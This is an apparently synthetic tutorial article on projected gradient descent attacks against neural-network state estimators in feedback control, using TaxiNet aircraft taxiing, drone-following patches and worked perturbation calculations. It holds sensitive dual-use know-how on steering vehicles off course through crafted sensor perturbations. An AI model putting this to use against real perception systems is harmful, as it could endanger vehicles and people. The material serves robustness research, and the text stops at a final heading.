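# Projected gradient descent attacks on neural-network state estimators in control loops

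## A learned estimator inside a feedback loop

A state estimator is the part of a control system that works out from sensor readings where a machine is and how it is moving. When the sensor is a camera, engineers often train a neural network as the estimator, because nobody can write down a formula that turns pixels into metres. But a very small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output a lot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for finding such changes. It uses the network's gradients to adjust the input step by step, and after each step it brings the total change back within a fixed limit. If the network's output is used to steer a vehicle, an error in that output makes the vehicle move incorrectly. How far an attacker can push a vehicle this way, and what can prevent it, depend on both the network and the system around it.

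### The loop

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, a paper on protecting such systems from attack, describe the system with four relations. Leaving out ordinary sensor noise, they are:

- xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ): the state evolves.
- yₜ = h(xₜ): the sensors deliver a measurement.
- x̂ₜ = L(yₜ): the network gives an estimate of the state.
- uₜ = K(x̂ₜ): the controller sends a command.

The subscript t counts time steps. For an aircraft taxiing down a runway, the state x consists of its distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway, and the command u is a steering angle. The function f models the physics, giving the state one step later from the present state and command. The disturbance d represents effects that f leaves out, such as outside forces, worn actuators and errors in the model. Engineers do not know d in advance, but they usually assume it stays within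 known limits.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the camera, h, has no closed-form description, because the image depends on lighting and weather as well as on the state. Researchers therefore take their images from a flight simulator or from a second network that imitates the camera. The estimator L, by contrast, is a fixed formula after training, so anyone who has its weights can compute how its output responds to each pixel.

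The safe set contains the states that the machine must stay within. Rober and colleagues define it with a function c(x) that is zero or more for every safe state, for instance the distance to the nearest boundary. For the taxiing aircraft, the boundaries are the runway edges, 10 m either side of the centreline. Safety depends on the true state x, but the controller receives only the estimate x̂, so an aircraft can roll onto the grass while its estimate stays on the centreline.

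### TaxiNet, the running example

Most of the published work on this problem studies TaxiNet, a neural network that takes an image of the runway and outputs two numbers: the cross-track error, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that looked for ways to guarantee the safety of machines with learned components. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), research teams tested their tools on centreline tracking and obstacle avoidance, in a simulator and on a small test aircraft.

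*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) gives the fullest account of the original task. The camera faces forward from the right wing, and a handwritten controller turns the two estimates into steering. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. For simulated runs that began up to 8 m off the line, Fremont and colleagues relaxed this requirement by giving the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

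TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Dim morning light, a crossing runway and the aircraft's own shadow caused failures without any attacker. Retraining on a wider range of images, with extra ones from the difficult stretches of runway, raised the success rate to 86%. Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as "a simple prototype not intended for deployment".

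There is also more than one TaxiNet. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines a 24-layer network that takes 360 × 200 pixel colour images. Its cross-track estimates were wrong by 1.185 m on average over 11,108 images, which is uncomfortably close to the 1.5 m that Boeing allowed for the aircraft itself. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar taxiing pipeline with about a hundred layers and over two million parameters.

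The version that matters most for attacks is far smaller. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the image to greyscale, and shrank it to 8 × 16 pixels by averaging the brightest points in each block. They then shifted the pixel values so that their mean was always 0.5, which makes the network less sensitive to overall brightness. The network has three small hidden layers. They expected a small network with a small input to resist perturbation better, and they wanted verification software to be able to analyse it quickly. The network did well in 400 ordinary simulated runs, with the aircraft an average of 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds and never more than about 1 m away. Those runs were gentler than the ones Fremont and colleagues used,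 because the aircraft started no more than 5 m off the centreline and the time of day was always between 9 am and 3 pm.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, took this small network, wrote out the rest of the loop and published their code. With p for the cross-track error, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle, and with disturbances left out, their equations are:

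- pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + T · v · sin θₜ
- θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + T · (v/ℓ) · tan φₜ
- φₜ = −0.74 · p̂ₜ − 0.44 · θ̂ₜ

The speed v is 5 m/s, and the distance ℓ between the front and back wheels is 5 m. Rober and colleagues set the time step T to 0.1 s. The last equation is a proportional controller, so the correction grows in proportion to the estimated error. With the angles in degrees, if the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 m off the line and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers it 3.7° back towards the line. Rober and colleagues cap the steering at 12° either way.

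Researchers keep using the TaxiNet problem because it is simple and, unlike toy examples, came from industry. The state has two numbers and the image only 128, the physics fits on two lines, and leaving the runway is an unambiguous failure. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) still includes a TaxiNet problem among its four test cases. The benchmark may be getting too easy for some purposes. Akinwande and colleagues use it only to test how well their models imitate the camera, because others have already verified it, and run their own verification on an emergency-braking problem.

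"Safe" means within 1.5 m of the centreline in Boeing's requirement, 8 m in the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, and 10 m in the one by Rober and colleagues, so an attack that fails by one standard may succeed by another. None of these results describes an aircraft in service. Boeing (2025) reported tests of automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site, with pilots on board, but did not mention TaxiNet or a neural network.

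### Gradients and the Jacobian

PGD uses gradients. The gradient of a function with one output lists, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. An estimator has several outputs, each with its own gradient, and stacking these gradients as rows gives a matrix called the Jacobian, J. For the small TaxiNet, J has two rows (cross-track and heading) and 128 columns (the pixels).

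For a small perturbation Δ, the Jacobian predicts the new estimate:

L(y + Δ) ≈ L(y) + JΔ

An attacker can move the estimate a long way by changing every pixel slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each of the 128 pixels has a slope of 1 m per unit on the cross-track estimate, some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the estimate by 2 cm. Changing all 128 by 0.02, each in the direction its slope favours, moves it by 2.56 m. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. The approximation gets worse as Δ grows because J changes with the image, so PGD takes several steps and recomputes the slopes at each one.

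### What an estimator is not

Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns image classifiers, which choose a label from a list. An attack on a classifier succeeds only when it changes the label. An estimator returns numbers on a continuous scale, so almost any change to the image shifts the estimate a little. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and how large a shift matters depends on the vehicle. For an aircraft on a 20 m runway, half a metre matters little in the middle and a great deal at the edge. Some tools certify a limit on how much the output can change when each pixel changes by a limited amount. Julian and colleagues point out that such a certificate cannot by itself determine how much perturbation the aircraft can safely tolerate.

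Some studies treat TaxiNet as a classifier. Păsăreanu and colleagues sort the cross-track output into five bins and the heading output into three, because their model of the controller works in discrete steps. This simplifies the analysis but hides any error that stays within one bin.

A classical filter also differs from TaxiNet in using a model of the motion. The best-known example, the Kalman filter, predicts the new state from the last estimate and the last command, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Scarbro and Mangal set out the general form for a system with a finite number of states. The filter keeps a probability for each state, moves those probabilities forward through the motion model, multiplies each by the chance of getting the latest observation in that state, and rescales the results to add up to one.

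TaxiNet has no memory of this kind. At 5 m/s an aircraft travels half a metre in a tenth of a second, so its cross-track position cannot jump by 4 m between two images taken that far apart. A filter would discount such a jump, while L passes it straight to the controller. Adding a filter may not solve the problem, however. The standard Kalman filter is optimal for errors that follow a bell curve, and Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that a learned network's errors will not. They treat the network as a "virtual sensor", a noisy instrument whose error is bounded but has no assumed pattern, and design the controller for the worst case within that bound. An attacker's errors fit that description much better than they fit a bell curve. The distinction between estimators with and without memory is also not sharp, since Rober and colleagues,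 in another of their examples, give a network the last three measurements instead of one.

Unlike TaxiNet, an end-to-end policy maps images directly to commands without producing a state estimate. The difference can be small when the controller is simple. Julian and colleagues merged their linear steering law into the network's last layer, which is also linear, and got a single network from image to rudder command. A separate estimate gives people a quantity in metres and degrees that they can compare with the truth. Fremont and colleagues used it to diagnose their failed runs. When they reran the failures with the true values in place of the network's output, every run met the requirement, so the fault lay with the network and not the controller. The separate estimate also helps an attacker, who can pick a specific false position and push the estimate towards it.

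### Why a loop differs from a single prediction

When a network labels a photograph wrongly, the next photograph is unaffected. In a loop, today's error changes tomorrow's state and therefore tomorrow's measurement.

The taxi equations show how this happens. Suppose the aircraft is rolling exactly along the centreline and the network wrongly reports that it is 2 m to one side. The controller commands about 1.5° of steering. A tenth of a second later, the heading has turned by 0.15° but the sideways position has not changed. One step after that, the aircraft has moved sideways by just over a millimetre. A single bad estimate therefore does almost no harm, and the next good one starts to correct it. Errors that keep the same sign do more harm, because each adds to the changes in heading and position that earlier ones caused. The camera's view also changes with the heading, so the network's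 next input is an image it would not have received without the first mistake.

The new image may well be harder for the estimator. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports that when the aircraft is near the runway's edge and points away from the centreline, less of the runway is in view and TaxiNet's estimates go wrong. A first error can thus move the aircraft to a position where larger errors follow without any further attack.

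Dean and colleagues express this dependence as a bound. Under a smoothness assumption, the network's error at a state is at most its error at a nearby training example plus S times the distance between them, where S limits how fast the error can grow with distance. The bound is useful only while the machine stays close to its training data, which it does only while the errors are small. They therefore require a controller for which the drift caused by an error adds a smaller error than the original.

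Research on self-driving cars has found the same gap between single predictions and closed-loop behaviour. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) attributes the build-up of planning errors to each action changing the next observation. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven driving planners on how far their predicted paths lay from a reference path and how well they drove in simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few planners, and the planner with the smallest prediction error had the second-worst driving score. Another score based on single predictions, which penalises collisions and leaving the drivable area, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight planners. So a test on single predictions can be informative if it measures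 the right thing. However, these were planners rather than state estimators, and they were not under attack.

Julian and colleagues concluded that checking TaxiNet on one image at a time could not determine whether the aircraft was safe. They instead searched for sequences of small image disturbances and found some that took the aircraft off the taxiway.

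## What the attacker may change and what it knows

Any search for small disturbances needs a definition of "small". Most researchers on this problem use the l-infinity budget, ε, which is the most by which the attacker may change any single entry of the measurement. If Δᵢ is the change to entry i, the rule is

−ε ≤ Δᵢ ≤ ε for every i,

or ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε for short, where ‖Δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any one entry. The rule does not limit how many entries change, so an attacker may move all of them by the full ε.

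### A cube, a ball and a patch

For a measurement with two entries, the allowed perturbations fill a square with sides of length 2ε. For three entries they fill a cube, and for the 128 pixels of the small TaxiNet, a 128-dimensional cube. At a corner of the cube, every entry has changed by exactly ε. As long as the Jacobian's straight-line prediction holds, the perturbation that moves one output furthest lies at a corner. The estimate then moves by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which was 2.56 m for ε = 0.02 in the earlier illustration.

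An l2 limit instead restricts the overall length of the perturbation: √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …) ≤ r. The allowed set is a ball of radius r, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. With r = 0.02, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over 128 pixels can change each by only 0.0018, and the shift in the same illustration falls to 0.23 m. The attacker is therefore much weaker than under a per-pixel limit of the same size, and the ball would need a radius of about 11ε to contain the whole cube.

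A patch limits which pixels change but not by how much. Switching three pixels between black and white could move the illustrative estimate by up to 3 m if the slopes stayed the same over such a large change, which is doubtful. An estimator that tolerates every perturbation in a small cube may still fail when somebody puts a poster next to the runway, because the poster changes pixels by far more than the cube allows.

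### The units of ε

Rober and colleagues attack runway images with ε = 0.021 and, in another experiment, four distance readings with ε = 0.05. The two values of ε can't be used to rank the attacks by strength, because they are on different scales. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.021 is about 5 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. The distances are in metres, so 0.05 is 5 cm, for a vehicle that moves within a 10 m square.

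Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply ε to raw sensor values and note that this makes their budgets specific to each task. They use 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator and up to 0.20 in others. If a measurement mixes metres with radians, a single ε also treats 0.1 metres and 0.1 radians as equal. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a study of classifiers that detect phishing and network intrusions, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) first divide each input by its standard deviation, so their ε of 0.30 means 0.3 standard deviations whatever the original unit.

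The limit of 5 grey levels applies to the 128 pixels left after Julian and colleagues' preprocessing. If somebody brightened the whole camera image evenly before that step, the shift to a fixed mean would remove the change.

### A new budget at every time step

The attacker normally gets a new perturbation budget with each measurement. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, the search restarts from the new observation at every control step, and the only limit is ε at that step. Over a 30-second taxi run with ten images a second, the attacker can therefore make 300 separate perturbations.

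An attacker who can reach only some of the images is weaker. *ARB4WM* (2026) compares schedules for attacking world models, networks that learn to predict their surroundings and keep a running internal state. Attacks on every frame did the most damage. Attacks that began halfway through did less, and when attacks were sparse, the clean frames partly restored the internal state. TaxiNet has no internal state, so one clean image gives an estimate unaffected by the earlier attack, but the aircraft remains where the earlier errors took it.

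Some estimators read a window of recent measurements. In the experiment with distance readings, the network takes the last three sets of four readings, or twelve numbers. At time t the attacker can change only the newest four, because the other eight are already in memory, including any changes the attacker made earlier. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) makes this point about a detector that compares each new frame with earlier ones. To corrupt the earlier frames too, an attacker must start sooner, which gives the defender more chances to notice. A safety guarantee must still allow for errors in all twelve numbers, because the attacker could change each one when it arrived.

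Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, criticise earlier attacks for changing stored observations. Their own attacker can read the victim's memory but not write to it. They argue that an attacker who could rewrite the memory would not need carefully computed perturbations.

### White-box access and its substitutes

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes attackers of control loops by what they know in advance, which data they can read and which data they can alter. The usual PGD attacker knows the estimator completely, reads every measurement before the estimator does, and can alter every entry within the budget.

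White-box access means complete knowledge of the network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, a study of power grids and water treatment, consider it highly unlikely in practice because operators keep their models in well-protected control centres. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) assumes white-box access in order to study the worst case. The most damage a fully informed attacker could do is an upper limit for any less informed attacker with the same budget.

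Tests with weaker attackers can also be misleading. Rajhans and Khawarev ran two attacks on a phishing classifier without access to its internals. The first estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs and left its accuracy at 0.98, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30. The second searched at random and cut that average to 0.36. The first attack alone would have made the classifier look very robust.

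An attacker can sometimes get the network. Some networks are public, and *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attacker could buy the same product and reverse-engineer it. An attacker who can't get the network can compute a perturbation on a substitute and hope that it transfers to the real one.

How well an attack transfers to networks it wasn't designed for varies a lot. Xie and colleagues tested printed umbrellas against drones that follow a person by camera. Their most effective design had an average success score of 53.6% on the networks it was made for and 4.0% on others. A simpler design did worse with full knowledge of the network (33.9%) but transferred better (13.1%). A low average transfer rate doesn't rule out a single pattern that works on a product many people own. Only one of the umbrellas fooled commercial drones, but it fooled all three models they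 tried, each tested in ten flights. One model, starting 12 m from the person, came within 9 m in 60% of flights. The other two, which normally follow at about 2 m, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights.

Fan and colleagues built their substitute from recordings of safe driving and practice in a matching environment, without querying the victim network. Their victim was an end-to-end policy on a small robot car, so the result applies to estimators only by analogy. The car left its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs with the substitute, in all 5 runs with the real network's gradients, and in none of the 5 runs with random noise of the same size. The method was less reliable in simulation, where it failed to beat random noise in 3 of 15 combinations of task and budget.

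### Access to the data

PGD studies usually assume that the attacker can change the sensor's output before it reaches the estimator. An attacker with this access could do much more harm than by shifting pixels by 5 grey levels. In a replay attack, for example, the attacker feeds old recordings to the controller and, as Teixeira and colleagues point out, needs no knowledge of the system's design. Tekgul and Marchal reply that such crude changes are easy to detect, and that an attacker would use small perturbations to avoid notice.

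This reply is only partly convincing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found a lack of concrete security scenarios in which an attacker is limited to small perturbations. It urged researchers either to study more realistic attackers or to justify the limit on other grounds.

The attacker must also finish before the next measurement arrives. Tekgul and Marchal meet this deadline by computing one perturbation in advance and adding it to every image, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds. With ε as low as 0.01, this wiped out the scores of some game-playing networks.

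### Patches carried by a drone

An attacker who cannot reach the data can try to change what the camera sees. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, did this with printed patches on a second drone. The victim, also a small drone, followed a person using a state estimator called PULP-Frontnet, a public network that estimates the person's position and orientation relative to the drone. The attack was targeted, with each patch meant to make the network output a false position that the attacker had chosen. The researchers had white-box access to the network and about 6,000 images, and they added noise and distortion during the design so that a patch would still work if it was placed imperfectly.

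In flight, the researchers wanted the victim to follow a curve that stayed within half a metre to either side. The victim was on average 0.57 m from this curve with only a person present and no attack, 0.47 m with only the attacking drone present, and 0.34 m with both present. These improvements are modest, since the distances varied by more than 0.2 m within each experiment. The researchers also acknowledge that the person's path helped to produce the last figure. The patch caused so much drag that the attacking drone could not fly fast. The experiment shows that a patch can pull such a drone off its task, but with only loose control over its path.

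Even a small gap in the attacker's knowledge could matter. The victim ran a version of the network with rounded weights. The researchers designed some patches on this version and others on the unrounded network, then tested both on the rounded one. Designing on the unrounded network raised the average error from the false target only slightly with their best method, from 0.046 to 0.052, but quadrupled it with another, from 0.048 to 0.192.

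Outdoor conditions add more variation. According to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), patches seen from the air are harder to make work than patches at ground level because of large distances, changes in scale and viewpoint, lighting and weather. The paper also notes that results can differ strongly between cameras.

### Knowledge of the controller

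To choose a harmful target x*, the attacker often needs only a rough idea of how the controller will respond, not its exact formula. For example, any controller that keeps an aircraft on a line will steer left if the estimate is too far right. Rober and colleagues apply the same logic to a vehicle that drives in a circle. Their attack pulls the estimate towards the centre, so the vehicle moves outwards to correct an error that does not exist. Teixeira and colleagues found that an attacker with limited knowledge of a system and no information about its current state can drive it into an unsafe region by adding a bias to the data. Exact knowledge helps more when the attacker wants to evade a detector or plan many steps ahead.

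### Measurements that depend on each other

The cube treats every entry as free to change on its own, which is often wrong for sensors other than cameras. Li and colleagues give the example of three electric current meters, where the first measures a wire that splits into the two wires measured by the others. By Kirchhoff's law the first reading must equal the sum of the other two, and a standard check for bad data would catch any other combination. The perturbations therefore have to satisfy

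Δ₁ = Δ₂ + Δ₃.

The changes that satisfy this equation form a flat slice through the cube, and the slice misses all eight corners. If the attacker raised the second and third readings by ε each, the first would have to rise by 2ε, which exceeds the budget. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls only some of the sensors and cannot read the rest. In their simulations of a power grid and a water treatment plant, attacks within all these limits still deceived the neural networks meant to detect them.

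The four distance readings are linked in a similar way. They all depend on one position with two coordinates, so most combinations of four changes produce distances that fit no position. A 5 cm mismatch may be hard to tell from ordinary noise, but a larger one could reveal the attack. Changes that respect such links all lie inside the cube, so a guarantee that covers the whole cube also covers attackers limited to those changes, though it may be stricter than necessary.

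### Sensor error without an attacker

The other reason for the small-change rule is that the l-infinity model is also useful when nobody is attacking. If a manufacturer guarantees a rangefinder to within 5 cm, a cube with ε = 0.05 contains every combination of errors that four such instruments can make. The model requires no assumptions about how likely each error is or whether the errors are independent. In one example, Rober and colleagues use this same limit for ordinary sensor noise and hold the error at its maximum for the whole run.

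It suits cameras less well. The shadows and dim morning light that misled TaxiNet in Fremont and colleagues' simulations can easily change a pixel by more than 5 grey levels. Raising ε enough to include such changes would also allow every pixel to change that much independently, which might make the runway unrecognisable.

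## Building the perturbation step by step

An attacker with a budget of ε has too many possible perturbations to try one by one. PGD uses the network's gradients to find a damaging one, and each step relies on the fact that a linear function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner.

### The sign step

Suppose that the estimator has a single output, the cross-track position, and that it is linear:

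L(y) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₁₂₈y₁₂₈ + b

The weight wᵢ is the distance in metres by which the estimate moves when pixel i goes from black to white, and b is a constant. A perturbation Δ then shifts the estimate by w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₁₂₈Δ₁₂₈. Because every pixel has its own budget, the attacker can make each term as large as possible without giving anything up elsewhere. Δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so the term wᵢΔᵢ can't exceed ε|wᵢ|. It reaches that value when

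Δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ),

where the sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The whole shift is then ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₂₈|), and no other perturbation in the cube produces a larger one.

A pixel's weight determines which way it moves but not how far. Even a pixel that barely affects the estimate moves by the full ε, because its unused budget can't be transferred to another pixel. Under an l2 limit, the pixels share one budget, so each moves in proportion to its weight. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive a general formula that gives the sign step for the cube and this proportional step for the ball.

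In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy applied the sign step to a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the step raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The step is exact for a linear model, so no attack within the same cube could have lowered the classifier's score for the correct digit any further.

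### Aligned signs and random signs

Suppose each of the 128 weights has a magnitude of 0.05, some positive and some negative, and ε is 0.021, the value Rober and colleagues use for TaxiNet. Each pixel can then move the estimate by up to 0.021 × 0.05 = 0.00105 m. If the attacker gives each pixel's change the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to 128 × 0.00105 ≈ 0.134 m.

If each sign is chosen by a coin toss instead, the mean shift in the estimate is zero. The variances of the 128 contributions add, so the standard deviation of the shift is √128 × 0.00105 = 0.012 m. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the estimate 128/√128 = √128, or about 11.3, times as far as a typical random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

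This ratio grows with the size of the image. The larger TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues examined takes 360 × 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, so the ratio would be about 465 if the weights were equal in size. Unequal weights reduce it. If one pixel accounted for nearly all of the estimate's sensitivity, random noise would do about as much damage as a careful attack. Goodfellow and colleagues give the shift as εmn for n inputs with weights of average size m, so it grows with n while the largest change to any one input stays the same.

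Gradient-based perturbations also outperform random noise on trained regression networks. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate a person's drowsiness or reaction time from electrical recordings of the brain. They tried to raise the output, which averaged between 0.24 and 0.54, by at least 0.2. Repeated sign steps succeeded on nearly every recording, while random noise with about the same overall length as the largest attack perturbations never did.

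### One full iteration

A trained network's slopes change with the image, so PGD takes steps of size α, usually smaller than ε, and recomputes the slopes after each one. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) attacked a network that adds colour to greyscale pictures. Repeated steps lowered the quality of the output by more than 10 decibels compared with a single step, which means the mean squared error was more than ten times as large.

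In the first version of GUARDIAN, from February 2026, Rober and colleagues build a targeted perturbation with this rule:

Δ(0) = 0

Δ(k+1) = P[Δ(k) − α · sign(∇D(L(y + Δ(k)), x\*))]

k counts PGD iterations. The measurement y stays fixed, so all iterations use the same image. The attacker wants to reduce D, here the squared distance between the estimate and the target x\*, so the gradient ∇D has a minus sign. ∇D lists how fast D changes with each entry of the perturbation. P is the projection that gives the method its name. If the allowed perturbations form a cube, P replaces any entry above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε.

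An iteration begins with the attacker adding the current perturbation to the image and running the network on the result, which gives an estimate x̂. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, then works back from the cost to the pixels. The result is

∇D = 2Jᵀ(x̂ − x\*).

Each pixel's entry in the gradient is twice the sum, over all outputs, of the pixel's slope on that output times the output's remaining gap. With a single output that is still below its target, the gap is negative, so subtracting the gradient's sign brightens pixels with positive slopes and darkens those with negative slopes. This is the sign step from the linear case. Backpropagation computes the gradient without writing out the Jacobian, which is convenient for large networks. Balda and colleagues calculate that the Jacobian of a network with a 680 × 480 colour picture as both input and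 output would have about 800 billion entries.

The attacker then moves every entry by α and clips the result. The rule above clips only to the budget, but a real sensor's range also limits each pixel's value. The table shows one iteration on three pixels, with ε = 0.021 and α = 0.005, for an attacker who wants to raise the cross-track estimate.

| Clean pixel value | Slope on the estimate | Δ before | After the step | After clipping to ±ε | After clipping to valid values |
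|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | positive | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.990 | positive | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 0.300 | negative | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

The first pixel reaches the limit of its perturbation budget. The second has budget left but is already almost white, so it can only rise by 0.010. Neither limit restricts the third pixel.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combine the two kinds of clipping in one formula. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbed value v becomes

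min(1, yᵢ + ε, max(0, yᵢ − ε, v)).

The same formula works for a rangefinder if its shortest and longest possible readings replace 0 and 1. Clipping to valid values can only weaken the attack. If a pixel in the linear example is already white and has a positive weight, it cannot contribute to an upward shift, so the largest possible upward shift is less than ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

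Researchers differ on when to clip the image to the valid range. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD searches progress, clips after every update. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which attacks the image encoder of a vision-language model, clips only once, at the end. Its final image is also valid, but some of the earlier gradients may be computed on images that no camera could produce.

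Cameras usually store brightness in whole grey levels, and rounding a perturbation at the end can undo part of it. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), an attack on a system that plans movements from images, deals with this by taking 100 ordinary sign steps and then 20 steps of one whole grey level each. The result is a valid 8-bit image that needs no rounding.

### An attack that never starts

Sometimes the attacker has no particular false position in mind and simply wants the estimate to be as wrong as possible. An obvious choice is then to maximise the squared distance from the clean estimate:

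U(Δ) = ‖L(y + Δ) − L(y)‖²

Combined with the start at Δ = 0, this choice fails completely. The gradient is

∇U = 2Jᵀ[L(y + Δ) − L(y)],

with J computed at y + Δ. At Δ = 0 the two terms in the bracket are equal, so the bracket is zero and so is every entry of the gradient, however sensitive the network may be. The sign of zero is zero. The first step therefore leaves the perturbation at zero, and every later step does the same. After a thousand iterations the attacker still has the clean image, and a careless tester could conclude that the estimator is perfectly robust.

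The search fails because it starts at a minimum of U, where the gradient is zero. U is a squared distance, so it can't be negative, and it equals zero at the starting point Δ = 0.

Attacks on classifiers rarely start with a zero gradient, because their cost usually compares the network's output with the correct label. The slope is nonzero even when the classifier gives that label a probability of 98%. The gradient is zero at the start, however, when the reference is the classifier's own clean output. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which uses such perturbations to train classifiers, addresses this by starting with a random direction and using the curvature of the cost to turn it towards the steepest increase. One round of this was enough for good results. Balda and colleagues describe the same problem for regression and move to a random nearby point before computing the gradient.

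A random start is also the simplest remedy for PGD. The attacker draws each entry of Δ(0) at random between −ε and ε, which moves the estimate slightly and makes the bracket nonzero. In the 128-pixel example, such a start shifts the estimate about 7 mm left or right, and the sign steps then carry it to 13.4 cm on the same side. Whether the aircraft seems too far left or too far right is therefore random. This hardly matters in a test on single images, but it may matter a lot in a control loop, because the attacker starts afresh with each image and errors that keep switching sides largely cancel out in the aircraft's motion.

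Another remedy is to measure the distance from the true state instead of the clean estimate. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) run PGD this way from the clean input on several regression tasks, including predicting house prices and the wear of a ship's engine. This works because a trained network's estimate almost never equals the true state exactly. The initial error can be tiny because the sign function discards size, so an error of a micrometre gives the same first step as an error of a metre.

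With a linear, one-output estimator, this version always enlarges the existing error. If the clean estimate is 0.10 m too far to the right, the attack in the example increases that error to 0.234 m. A random start could push the estimate the other way, leaving it only 0.034 m to the left of the truth. This version requires the attacker to know the true state, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a real runway.

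Using a target also removes the problem. The first gradient in the rule of Rober and colleagues is 2Jᵀ[L(y) − x\*], and the gap L(y) − x\* is nonzero whenever the target differs from the clean estimate. Their attack can therefore start from Δ = 0. With two outputs, the contributions of the two gaps could still cancel for a particular pixel, but they are unlikely to cancel for all 128 pixels at once.

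### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ by one sign in the update. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a study of why classifiers are vulnerable, writes both as a single formula with a ±. The attacker subtracts the step to approach a target and adds it to move away from a reference.

Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because untargeted attacks on a classifier with many labels could produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Their target was the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Untargeted attacks on estimators have a similar problem. On TaxiNet, such an attack moves the estimate in whichever direction the network is most sensitive, which may be mostly heading for one image and mostly cross-track position for the next. A targeted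 attack usually produces a smaller error, but the attacker can keep the error in the same direction over time. The most harmful direction depends on how the aircraft moves.

The attacker can choose a target that the estimate cannot reach. Suppose the target is 4 m to the right, but the budget allows a shift of only 0.134 m. The estimate never gets there, so every step points the same way and the search ends at a corner of the cube. For a linear estimator with one output, a target 40 m to the right would give exactly the same perturbation, because the target determines only whether the estimate is pushed left or right.

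A target within reach makes the search behave differently. As soon as the estimate passes it, the gap changes sign and all the pixels step back, so the estimate hops around the target by an amount that depends on α. Meng and colleagues avoid this with a one-sided cost:

max(L(y) + t − L(y + Δ), 0)

The loss falls steadily until the estimate has risen by t, where it reaches zero and the search stops. Its slope is nonzero at Δ = 0, so the attack can start from zero perturbation even though the loss uses the clean estimate as its reference. This one-sided loss suits an attacker who wants an error of at least t and doesn't mind a larger one.

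### Two outputs and many

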